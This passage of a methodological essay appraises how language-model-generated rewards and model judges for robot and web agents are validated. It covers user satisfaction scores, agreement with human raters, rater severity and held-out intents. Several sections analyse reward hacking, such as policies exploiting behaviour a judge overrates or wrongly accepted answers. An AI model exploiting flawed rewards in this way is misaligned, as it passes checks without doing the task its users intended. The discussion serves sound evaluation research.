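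These limits had technical reasons. For example, the reward code didn't have access to enough of the robot's history to check whether it had already paused. Srivastava and colleagues also accepted some requests that broke the rules, to show where the system failed. Even so, the 86% comes mostly from requests that the researchers thought their system might fulfill. A person at home wouldn't know that "put the cup down and let go" was a difficult request.

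The experts' 78% also excludes requests that they found hard to interpret. The experts rated ROSETTA's interpretation, plan and code separately, and the researchers multiplied the three ratings for each request. The averages for the individual ratings appear to include the excluded requests.

| Settings | Interpretation | Plan | Code | Product of the three averages | Reported match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
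| Direct control | 95.7% | 87.3% | 84.6% | 71% | 78.1% |
| Ready-made skills | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 60% | 78.6% |

The last two columns don't have to match exactly, because an average of products is higher than the product of the averages when good ratings tend to occur together. But a gap of 19 points is hard to explain by this effect alone, so the exclusions probably raised the figure considerably.

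There is a case for leaving out requests that an expert doesn't understand, because she can't sensibly judge whether the code matches them. But these are also the requests where a system most needs to recover what the user meant. The annotator who wrote the request knew what she meant, so her own verdict would be better evidence.

### When the user changes her goal

A satisfaction score can be difficult to interpret. In one sequence, for example, the robot had pushed a ball to a target, and the annotator made four requests.

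| Her request | The goal GPT-4o wrote | What the robot did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the ball as far to the right as possible. | The same | It pushed the ball all the way to the right. | 87.5 |
| Push it with the best spinning motion it can manage. | Push the ball to the goal position with a spinning motion. | It spun the ball sideways and pushed it to the right. | 75 |
| Perhaps use the gripper just to rotate the ball. | Rotate the ball directly towards the goal position. | It pushed the ball to the right of the target while rotating it. | 50 |
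| Stop pushing it to the goal position and make it spin in place. | The same | It slowly rotated the ball by twisting the gripper. | 100 |

The annotator wanted a spinning ball from the second request onwards and got it only after the fourth. The study counted these as three separate requests, though they were three attempts at the same wish. The average score is 78, close to the average for the whole study, and the scores could be read as showing a system that did well, had one setback and recovered.

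GPT-4o caused part of the delay. The annotator had replaced the target in her first request, but GPT-4o brought it back in the second round and kept it in the third, when she had asked only for the ball to rotate. She then had to tell the robot to stop aiming for a position she had never mentioned.

She may also have lowered her aims. After seeing the robot struggle, she suggested making the ball spin in place, which is probably easier than pushing it with a good spinning motion. She had given the second video a 75, called the task hard, and written, "Although it was not complete, I enjoyed it". Her score of 100 at the end could mean that the robot's behavior finally matched what she meant, that she had settled for something easier, or both.

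Another annotator adapted more clearly to the robot's limits. She wanted it to release a ball after placing it, but it held the ball above the bin. It did the same when she asked for the ball to go in the corner of the bin. She then told the robot not to move above the corner first, because "that's not going to work", and to put the ball straight down. This time the robot carried the ball to the corner. The researchers had told annotators that the robot should adapt to them, not the reverse, but they also report that annotators quickly learned not to ask for two things at once.

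People can reasonably change their goals. The participants in Blair and colleagues' experiment revised their idea of respect as they saw more examples, and a robot's owner may likewise revise what they want from it. Some of ROSETTA's annotators kept insisting on difficult requests, which lowered the later scores. To check whether annotators had lowered their aims, the ROSETTA researchers could have asked each one at the start to write down what she hoped to see at the end, then had her judge the last video against both that description and her latest request.

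### Ratings and expectations

People's expectations can also change their ratings when their goal stays the same. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 people, who each used one of three GPT models or three Claude models. Each participant first read a web page that described the model accurately, presented it as a better one or presented it as a worse one; 54 people read each version. Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

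Before using the model, participants who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The first group also gave higher average ratings for usefulness and ease of use, 4.21 out of 5 compared with 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The gaps narrowed during the three tasks but did not close. The description had no effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model participants actually used.

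The changes in ratings are especially relevant to ROSETTA. On average, people who had expected a poor model raised their ratings after using it, and people who had expected a good one lowered theirs. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted the change on both scales (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), as did the change in the participant's confidence in doing the tasks (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the participant's work didn't predict the change on either scale (−0.01 and 0.11).

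These correlations have a more ordinary explanation than the paper's title suggests. Participants reported their own expectations, confidence and impressions, so someone in a good mood may have given high answers to all three. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and errors in its scores would weaken any link between quality and the participants' ratings. The effect of the descriptions on first impressions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

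Nobody misled ROSETTA's annotators about the quality of the robot, and a short video of a robot leaves them less to imagine than a conversation would. But ROSETTA also measures change, and a poor video lowers annotators' expectations for the next one. The form also told annotators, "We tried to incorporate your feedback", which could have encouraged them to see an improvement. The researchers could have tested for these effects by sometimes including an unlabeled new video of a policy trained on the old reward. If annotators had often reported more satisfaction with that video, expectations would explain part of the 86%.

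### One round for methods designed for several

Srivastava and colleagues compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward on 30 additional requests, selected for difficulty, and reported 33% better human satisfaction with ROSETTA. For each request, each method wrote rewards and trained policies once, and the annotator chose among the resulting videos.

Eureka normally runs for five rounds and Text2Reward for about three, because both were designed to improve a reward for a fixed goal step by step. Srivastava and colleagues gave them one round to test how well a method adapts immediately. They think a user whose wishes keep changing should get a good result each time, without several rounds of correction. They also note that ROSETTA does more work within a round.

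This is a fair test of immediate adaptation, which many users would value, but it doesn't show which method would come closest to what a user intends if the user could keep commenting. In Eureka's running experiment, the agent hopped on one foot after two comments and won the students' vote after four. A second comparison could have given every method the same number of training runs and the same number of comments, then had the annotator judge the final policies.

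About 80% of requests changed what the task required, and 25% asked the robot to do the existing task better (a request could do both). ROSETTA did better than Eureka and Text2Reward on the first type, but they did as well or better on the second. The researchers expected this, since the two older methods were made for corrections.

The difference in success rates is even less informative about which system understands people better. According to the project page, Eureka and Text2Reward cannot change the requirements of a task, so they were bound to do badly on requests that needed such a change, however well they wrote rewards. The result does show that the ability to redefine success is useful.

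### Picking the best and worst videos

A user can also guide a language model without describing what she wants. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes six rewards and the researchers train an agent on each. A person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 receives the rewards behind those two videos, with information about how training went, and writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. The researchers count the whole process as 49 comparisons between two videos.

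Most of the experiments involved no people. The benchmark's formula picked the agents with the highest and lowest scores, so the choices contained no errors, doubts or changes of mind. ICPL scored about as high as Eureka on nine simulated tasks, although GPT-4 never saw the scores. Yu, Tan and colleagues present this as an easy first test, since a method that failed with perfect choices would be unlikely to work with people. But the same formula guided the search and graded the result, as in Eureka's own benchmark tests.

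The researchers then recruited seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks to make the choices, five for the benchmark tasks and two for a new one. As a baseline, GPT-4 wrote the same number of rewards without feedback. The improvements over this baseline come from the version published in 2026.

| Task | Formula makes the choices | Volunteers make the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadcopter | 52.4% | 55.4% |
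| Four-legged running | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanoid running | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Turning an object, first robot hand | 39.6% | 13.3% |
| Turning an object, second robot hand | 4.8% | 1.1% |

Yu, Tan and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% with the volunteers. Most of it comes from the quadcopter, where the score rose from −0.041 to −0.018. This is a large percentage because the score started close to zero, but the change is much smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.3. Without the quadcopter, the average improvement is about 9% with volunteers and 21% with the formula. The volunteers also worked with GPT-4o, while the baseline scores without feedback match those from the earlier experiments with the older GPT-4, so some of the 9% could come from the newer model.

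The volunteers' lower scores don't necessarily mean they chose badly. In one round of humanoid running, the volunteer rejected the agent with the highest score, 6.81, for one that scored 6.36. She may have misjudged its speed, or she may have preferred the way it ran, as most of the students did in Eureka's vote.

The new task, making a humanoid "jump like a real human", had no formula. Most agents lifted one leg first and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer picked an agent that tried to use both legs but never took off, rather than one that left the ground by pushing off with one leg. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the agent bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

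Her first choice shows that picking an option doesn't mean being satisfied with it. She picked an agent that was stuck on the ground because it looked like a better starting point, and presumably didn't think it had jumped like a human. In ROSETTA, the video an annotator liked best was both the one she rated and the basis for her next request.

Another 20 volunteers watched two videos in random order. Seventeen preferred the ICPL agent and three preferred an agent trained without feedback. If both videos had been equally appealing, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

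This was a harder comparison than the one in Eureka's vote. Both agents had the same instruction, and a person had picked each video. The other video was picked as the best result from 180 rewards, while ICPL needed about 36. More searching therefore can't explain ICPL's win, and the volunteer's guidance probably helped.

But the vote covered only one task and one pair of videos, and the published reward code comes from "a trial that successfully evolved a human-like jump". Two volunteers guided agents on this task, and the other trial may have gone less well. Yu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge having few participants but still conclude that ICPL can capture "nuanced human intentions". Like the students in Eureka's vote, the 20 voters said which video they preferred, not which jump looked more like a real person's.

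## Agreement between model scores and human scores

An agent may need thousands of scores during training, far more than a person can give by watching videos. Some researchers therefore have people and a language model score the same sample of rollouts. If the scores agree closely, the researchers use the model instead of people to test or reward agents. This comparison evaluates the model that supplies the reward, not an agent trained on it.

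### 400 routes through a maze

*Integrating LLMs and Decision Transformers for Language Grounded Generative Quality-Diversity* (Salehi and Doncieux, 2023) describes a simulated robot trained to follow instructions in a maze of household objects, such as going from the fridge to the cactus by way of the stove. GPT-4 received each instruction with a text record of the robot's route and gave a score from 0 to 1. The researchers used these scores to evaluate the robot, not to train it, but scores used as a reward would need the same check against human scores.

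Five people scored 400 pairs of instructions and routes, and the researchers averaged the scores. The researchers drew the routes at random from three versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training, so that the sample would include both good and bad routes. Most of GPT-4's scores were within 0.2 of the human average, and Salehi and Doncieux call the correlation "moderate".

A model can make small errors and still correlate poorly with human scores. If people score most routes near 0.7, a model that always outputs 0.7 will make small errors, but it's useless as a reward because it can't distinguish one route from another. The published correlations also look higher than they are because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If they used the usual conversion, 0.5 on their chart means no correlation.

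Mixing policies from early and late in training makes it easier for model and human scores to agree, since almost anyone can tell a robot that wanders from one that reaches its destination. Late in training, a reward has to separate good routes from slightly better ones, and the correlation across all 400 pairs could be high even if agreement on these closer comparisons is poor.

Salehi and Doncieux also adjusted GPT-4's prompt by trial and error to match the same human scores they used to measure agreement. Testing the prompt on new routes would have given a fairer figure, although a few wording changes probably can't fit 400 scores very closely.

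### Where the rollouts come from

More recent studies use larger samples. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, on 2,831 recordings of real robots. The models scored each recording from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The best model, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

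A thousand of the recordings show robots attempting tasks in RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies. The rest come from successful demonstrations. The researchers created failures by using language models to pair some videos with different instructions and by cutting other videos short. A person then checked whether each proposed score was justified, and the researchers discarded the examples where it wasn't. This removed mistakes, but it probably also removed recordings that people would have scored differently.

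One of their experiments shows how much agreement depends on the sample. A smaller model trained without the altered demonstrations had about the same error on the RoboArena recordings as the version trained on everything (0.797 and 0.806). On the whole benchmark, its error was much higher (1.450, compared with 0.845).

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with those of human experts on whether language-model agents had completed tasks on websites. The comparison covered 1,302 attempts by four agents. No judge reached 70% precision, so by the experts' verdicts, more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts would be rewarded for such failures.

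The experts also noted side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for. Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-4o mini with several kinds of input. Only about 7% of its side-effect warnings matched the experts' labels, and it missed between 24% and 68% of the side effects the experts found. A judge can therefore recognise success fairly well and still miss part of the user's intent.

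None of the behaviour in these three samples came from an agent trained on the scores of the model under test. The studies therefore don't measure how well model and human scores agree after such training, which pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour the model overrates.

### How a search finds overrated behaviour

Suppose a model scores 99% of behaviours correctly, and the true scores of those behaviours are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model gives the other 1% a score of 1 when their true score is 0. The correlation between the model's scores and the true scores is still 0.94, and the average error is only 0.01.

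Now suppose a search tries N independent behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it meets at least one overrated behaviour is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

| Behaviours tried | Chance of meeting an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 80 | 55% |
| 300 | 95% |

The search keeps an overrated behaviour whenever it finds one, because no correctly scored behaviour is likely to reach 1. A search over 300 candidates therefore ends with a worthless behaviour about 95% of the time.

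A sample of 400 rollouts would contain about four of these errors. They would not be visible in the correlation, but researchers could find them by looking at the rollouts where the model's score most exceeded the human score. A sample of only 40 rollouts would have a 67% chance of containing no such errors.

The 95% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular study, because real training doesn't draw behaviours independently. A learning algorithm changes a policy in small steps, so it may never reach an isolated overrated behaviour. It may also reach one much rarer than 1 in 100 if the scores rise along the way.

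*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing policy, called the base policy. Under its definitions, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed was associated with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained to increase average speed earned less true reward than the human drivers.

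A proxy reward can correlate with the true reward and still allow policy changes that raise the proxy but lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing its expected total never reduces the expected total of the true reward. When a policy may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. The result proves that harmful changes to a policy exist, but not that training will find them.

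Models with similar average error can still differ in how well they choose among existing recordings. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 robot recordings from Lee and colleagues' benchmark and reworded each instruction about nine times without changing its meaning. When the rewording used synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same average error, 1.00 and 1.01 points. But Sonnet scored the same recording as both a success and a failure in 5% of cases, while Gemini did so in 59%. When models had to pick the best of several recordings, those that gave fewer contradictory scores picked recordings with more real progress, even at similar average error.

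One remedy is to penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy's behaviour, on which the agreement was measured. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. Either remedy makes a check on sampled behaviour more informative about the trained agent, but the agent may also improve less.

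### What averaging over raters can and cannot do

Human scores contain errors too, and averaging over several raters reduces them. If the scores of any two raters have correlation ρ, the reliability of an average over k raters is

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The highest correlation a perfect model could be expected to reach with the average human score is the square root of that average's reliability. If the correlation between two individual raters is ρ = 0.5, this maximum is 0.71 with one rater, 0.91 with five and 0.97 with 15. A model's reported correlation can therefore rise considerably just because the researchers recruited more raters. To interpret it, readers need to know how well the raters agreed, which Salehi and Doncieux don't report.

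A model's scores can agree with a person's more often than two people's scores agree with each other. In Lù and colleagues' study, a second expert labelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. If the two experts made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 5.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them about 94% of the time.

Averaging can't remove errors that the raters share, such as those caused by common expectations. It also treats differences in interpretation as errors. Suppose someone tells the maze robot to avoid getting close to the carpet. Four raters give a route 9 out of 10 because the robot never touched the carpet, and a fifth gives it 1 because the robot passed right beside it. The average is 7.4. Now suppose the fifth rater gave the instruction because her baby was asleep on the carpet. The right score is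 then 1, but a model that answers 7.4 will appear perfectly accurate when compared with the average.

Adding raters other than the person who gave the instruction gives a better estimate of how people in general read it, but not of what that person wanted. In Blair and colleagues' experiment on respect, a network trained on everyone's labels predicted individual participants' judgements no better than chance. In the maze study's final test of the robot, there was no such person to ask, because language models had written the test instructions from recorded routes.

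### Strict and lenient raters

A correlation also conceals whether the model is stricter or more lenient than people. Rasch analysis, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates this separately. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to ratings of hateful comments on social media. Their model gives the odds that a rater chooses response k over the next lower response:

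log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is how hateful comment n is, and δ_i is the difficulty of question i, meaning how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to agree with the question. The severity of rater j, α_j, is how much evidence they need before giving a higher rating, and τ_k is the threshold for response k. For robot videos, θ_n could measure how well a rollout met a request. Separating these terms keeps the best rollouts from looking mediocre when a strict rater happens to score them.

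All nine language models in the main analysis were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a separate scale from the models' ratings alone, and it ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. Comparing the orderings alone would not have revealed the difference in severity.

That difference alone might do little harm in a reward, because adding one point to every episode's score doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the models' severity also varied by question. Of 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. Chance would produce about nine, even at a lenient 10% threshold. The models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but tended to require more evidence than expected for dehumanisation,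 violence and genocide.

Deviations like these could change which policy scores highest. Suppose a model needs little evidence to judge that a robot has cleared the table but overwhelming evidence to judge that the robot has damaged something. A fast, careless robot would then have an advantage over a slow, careful one. Sachdeva and Boudol did not study robots, so it is unclear whether vision-language models have this bias.

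The models also used the response scales for dehumanisation, violence and genocide inconsistently, with thresholds out of order. Yet they agreed well with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.758). Models can therefore agree closely even when a rating scale doesn't work as intended.

Researchers' choices also affect leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judges, which rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The judges' average ratings differed from the human ones by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but overrating and underrating cancel out in that figure. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.37 points for sentiment, and for toxicity it exceeded 0.5 with most judges. Changing only the rating scale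 shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mainly because of the scale from −3 to 3. People also agreed less about toxicity (alpha 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86).

In a second task, judges decided whether answers to difficult questions were correct, with accuracy ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 only by rejecting right ones. During training, an agent can learn to exploit wrongly accepted answers, while wrongly rejected ones mainly slow its learning. The comparison may be unfair to Gemini, since another Gemini model wrote the answers, and most of the labels treated as correct came from the judges' own majority vote.

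In the rating tasks, averaging the scores of three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. As with human raters, though, averaging does not remove any errors the judges share.

### What the check is good for

Measuring agreement is useful mainly because it can expose a bad reward before anyone trains an agent on it. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers compared its yes-or-no answers with their own labels for only 40 trajectories and found that it had accepted too many failures. They then counted a trajectory as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced these errors, though a higher threshold can also reject real successes.

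Researchers can also repeat the check easily by running every new model on the same recordings. The check is still uncommon in some fields. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

Lee and colleagues provide evidence that agreement predicts the results of training. In simulation, they trained robots on rewards from models of varying accuracy. The models' accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the robots' performance at 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three different rewards and tested each result 20 times.

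| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdicts | 75% | 90% |

On both tasks, the robot performed better when it was trained on scores from the model that agreed more closely with the human-checked scores. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone because it tests the behaviour that training produced. However, it covers only two models and two tasks, and the models in the simulation ranged from one with no training on the task to well-trained ones. The experiments show that agreement can distinguish a poor reward from a decent one, but they don't show how far an agent can optimise the decent one before its errors matter.

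Poor agreement doesn't always produce a poor agent, either. Agents can do much better than the labels they were trained on, as in Kwon and colleagues' matrix games. Researchers can check whether this has happened by having people score a second sample, drawn from the trained policy. The raters should include the person whose intent the reward is meant to capture.

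## Testing on held-out intents

The intent-holder's verdict is weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted their method to her request before she saw the agent. To find out whether the method will work for the next person, they need to test it on held-out intents, which they had not seen when they finalized the prompts, the environment and the success criterion.

### What researchers have to hold out

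A test can be new in five respects. Whatever stays familiar gives the researchers something to tune, often without noticing.

| What stays familiar | What the researchers can tune | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | They fit the prompt to the way a few people write. | The test users are students from the lab who know which requests work. |
| Goal | They put hints for this goal into the prompt. | The prompt includes a sample reward for stacking cubes, and the test is to stack plates. |
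| Wording | They rephrase the request until training succeeds. | "Clear the table" becomes "move every dish into the sink". |
| Environment | They add the variables that the request needs. | The simulator tracks the letter because an earlier robot threw it away. |
| Success criterion | They accept what the agent happened to do. | An ant on its back counts as lying down. |

Holding out one of these does not test the other four. The matrix games were a partial holdout. Kwon and colleagues tuned their prompt on Battle of the Sexes, then kept its structure for Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had not tuned the prompt on those three games, but the four goals were the same in every game. The researchers had also chosen and worded the goals and written the scoring rules.

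Tuning on one game can't explain the whole result. GPT-3's labels averaged 0.61 over the four games. If the games count equally, then even with a perfect 1.00 on the tuned game, GPT-3 averaged (4 × 0.61 − 1) / 3 = 0.48 on the other three. The prompt without a goal could have averaged at most 0.25 on those three. But the test doesn't show whether the prompt would work for a stranger who asks, in her own words, that neither player should feel cheated.

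### Known preferences, new flights

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested inferred rewards on choices that the speaker had never discussed. They paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to play a customer and a travel assistant. Each customer received a secret set of preferences and pretended they were her own. They consisted of random weights for eight flight features, such as price and airline, and each weight θ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A flight with features φ was worth

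r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₈φ₈

In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights. The customer described the best one in the first round. After that, the assistant could guess, winning 25 points or losing 100, or give up 20 points for another description. Customers therefore had a reason to reveal their lasting preferences as well as identify the best flight. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games, but they don't report how many workers took part.

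Their model draws two kinds of evidence from an utterance such as "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The utterance picks out one flight, whose price and stops hint at what the customer likes, and it suggests that she cares about the airline. For an utterance u and a set of flights M, the model assumes

p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

The first term is the chance that she would use these words to identify her best flight, and the second is the chance that she would use them to describe her preferences. The researchers set α to 0.5 and used Bayes' rule to update their estimate of θ after each utterance. They then generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the estimated and true weights favoured the same flight.

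| Source of the estimate | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Chosen flight only | 52.8% |
| Description of preferences only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight weights, known exactly | 60.2% |
| Four of the eight weights, known exactly | 64.7% |

The full model did slightly worse than one given the exact values of three weights and no information about the other five. But when a customer had just described the flight she wanted, a component of the model found that flight 74% of the time. A test on those flights alone would have overstated how well the model captured her preferences.

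The 59.1% is probably too high for typical customers, because the researchers tested the model on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. They also divided the data by game, so the test games had new goals, wording and flights but may have included workers from the training data. No agent learned from the inferred rewards by trial and error, so the experiment tests only the step from specification to reward.

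### Assigned or real preferences

When researchers assign preferences to customers, they know which choice is right for each one, so they can test a model on a thousand choices without asking anyone to make them. Random weights also produce customers with unusual tastes, so a model can't do well by assuming that everyone wants a cheap flight.

That advantage shows up in a later version of the flight task. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, simulated 624 users with different preferences over four features. After five rounds of feedback, three medium-sized language models chose the right flight only 37% or 38% of the time, barely better than guessing. An exact Bayesian calculation chose correctly 81% of the time.

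The researchers then recruited 500 people, who stated their own preferences and chose from five sets of flights. The same language models did well after one round but did not improve with further rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights. So when the preferences are real, a model can do well for many people without learning anything about them individually.

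However, an assigned preference contains only what the researchers put into it. The customer in Lin and colleagues' study has eight numbers on her screen and no unstated wishes. She has nothing like the intent-holder's wish about the unfinished letter on the table, which he or she would mention only after the robot had moved it. The customer also can't be wrong about what she wants, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that people's choices often conflicted with the preferences they had just stated. Accuracy was lower for real people than for simulated users, even with the exact calculation. Lin and colleagues leave real preferences to future work.

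*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) used a simple design to study real preferences. Researchers recruited about 40 people per condition through Prolific, a site for online studies. Participants answered questions about their own preferences for five minutes, then chose between the options in 15 new pairs. In one task, the options were news articles. A study of language-model rewards could use both assigned intents, to count errors exactly, and real ones, to find conditions that nobody thought to assign.

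### A protocol for held-out intents

A full test would go through six steps.

1. The researchers name a population and sample intent-holders from it. For a household robot, they might draw people over 70 from a housing association's list instead of taking volunteers who like robots.
2. Each person writes her request in her own words and hands it in. She then writes a separate list of what would count as success and what would count as failure. The list stays sealed until the final scoring, so neither the researchers nor the language model can use it.
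3. The researchers freeze the prompts, the code, the version of the language model, the training settings and the rule for choosing among candidate rewards. They do the same for a comparison agent from the harder end of the ladder described earlier.
4. They train several policies for each intent and have the language model produce a new reward each time, since both the reward and the training depend on chance.
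5. The intent-holder watches randomly chosen rollouts and gives an overall verdict. She and several outside raters then score the same rollouts against her list. None of them knows which method produced which agent.
6. The researchers report every intent, including those that no policy learned.

The order in the second step matters because writing the list first might remind the intent-holder of the letter, and she would then add it to the request. The test would then leave out the unstated conditions that make intent hard to capture.

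Her overall verdict is a check on the list. If a rollout meets every item and she still dislikes it, she left something off the list or changed her mind. If she likes a rollout that fails an item, that item mattered less than she had thought. Researchers should publish both the overall verdicts and the list results instead of choosing one after seeing the scores.

An intent can be unlearnable because the robot is too weak for the job or because the reward gives the agent too little guidance. A human expert with the same number of training runs could help tell these causes apart. Both cases still belong in the count, because either way the intent-holder has no working robot.

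### How much of this researchers already do

Robotics researchers have shown that people unfamiliar with a method can supply the goals for testing it. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to arrange a scene, write an instruction and run two policies without knowing which ones they were. The goals, wording and environments were therefore all new. The evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies.

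Evaluators decided for themselves what made one policy better, with no criterion fixed in advance. They regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. That is a sensible way to choose a robot, but a list of criteria sealed before the trial would show whether the evaluator already cared about speed before she watched the robot move.

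Atreya and colleagues report that their rankings matched an exhaustive comparison better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. Their rankings had an advantage because the exhaustive comparison used the same scenes and evaluators. The project also tested general-purpose policies that need no retraining for a new request, rather than language-model rewards.

Blind scoring is also practical with real robots. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) showed the operator only anonymous labels and rotated the order of the policies. The researchers restored each starting layout from photographs and ran five policies three times on each of 28 combinations of layout and instruction, for 420 trials. Their significance test counts each combination once, so repeated trials don't inflate the sample size.

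In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), outside raters first had to answer at least eight of ten quiz questions correctly, which someone picking between the two videos at random would do about 5% of the time. They then had to describe what each robot did before choosing between two videos. *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving* (2025) describes two studies in which outside raters judged chatbots that participants had built, one for overall quality and one for how well the chatbots avoided "anti-behavior". The second study resembles scoring against a list of failures.

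Qian and colleagues' study comes close to testing on held-out intents in some respects. They had GPT-4o write rewards for conditions on how an agent should do its task, such as a preferred order for chopping vegetables. They generated 24 candidate rewards per method in each environment and did not use the final score to choose among them. Thirty people recruited through Prolific, 15 for each of two environments, rated the agents without knowing which method had produced them.

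In the kitchen environment, agents trained with the researchers' method averaged 4.47 out of 5 for following the chopping order, compared with 1.70 for agents trained with a simpler form of reward. However, the researchers wrote the conditions themselves, and raters saw only agents that had completed the basic task. According to the paper, 71.43% of the rated agents received a perfect score from every rater. The published percentages imply that 14 agents were rated, so ten received perfect scores, which is 42% of all 24 candidates.

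Removing the failures is reasonable when a program can detect them, because a user could then ask for another reward. But 42% is closer to what they should expect from a single attempt. For the simpler reward, one candidate in 24 produced a perfect agent, so the comparison still strongly favours the researchers' method.

A study can also hold out requests while keeping the person the same. *TIGER* (2026) trained language models to suggest research ideas that suited a particular judge's taste, using 324 requests for training and 76 for testing. One human judge preferred the model trained for that judge over GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 pairs. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the judge favored the trained model. The paper also compared models trained for different judges, but those judges were language models.

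Preregistration would make such studies easier to trust. Researchers who preregister publish a dated plan before they collect data, including how many intents they will test and what will count as a failure. This keeps them from stopping after a lucky run or dropping awkward requests. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues mention preregistering their experiments. A sealed list similarly records the intent-holder's standard before the result can influence it.

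### Matching agents to requests

An identification test shows whether an agent's behaviour reflects one person's request more than other people's, whereas scoring against a list shows whether the agent did what that person asked. Raters watch a rollout and choose which of k written intents the researchers trained the agent for. If raters can't learn anything about the intent from the rollout, they will be right 1/k of the time on average, provided the researchers choose and order the options at random.

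The other answer options determine how much a correct answer means. Suppose raters see a negotiator from Kwon and colleagues' pilot and choose among "considerate", "polite", "stubborn" and "ambitious". A rater who can tell only that the agent gives way easily will eliminate the last two and be right half the time, twice the chance rate. If the options are "considerate", "polite", "compromising" and "push-over", the same rater can't eliminate any and will be right only 25% of the time.

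With options this similar, raters may do poorly even when every agent is good. Alice and Bob can only make, accept or reject offers, so a considerate negotiator and a polite one may make the same moves. Researchers can sometimes separate similar intents by changing the environment. If one person wants the robot to leave letters on the table and another wants it to leave letters and pens, raters can tell their agents apart only if there is a pen on the table.

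Some intents remain impossible to tell apart. Suppose two people both write "clear the table", and only their sealed lists show that one wants the leftovers kept. The language model receives identical requests, so no method that relies on those words alone can do better than chance at giving each person the right agent. The error comes from the specification, and avoiding it would require asking a question.

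A high identification rate doesn't prove success either. If a robot tips a kettle and misses the bucket, raters can tell that it was trained to pour, even though it failed to deliver the water. Raters should therefore identify the intent first and then score the rollout against the list.

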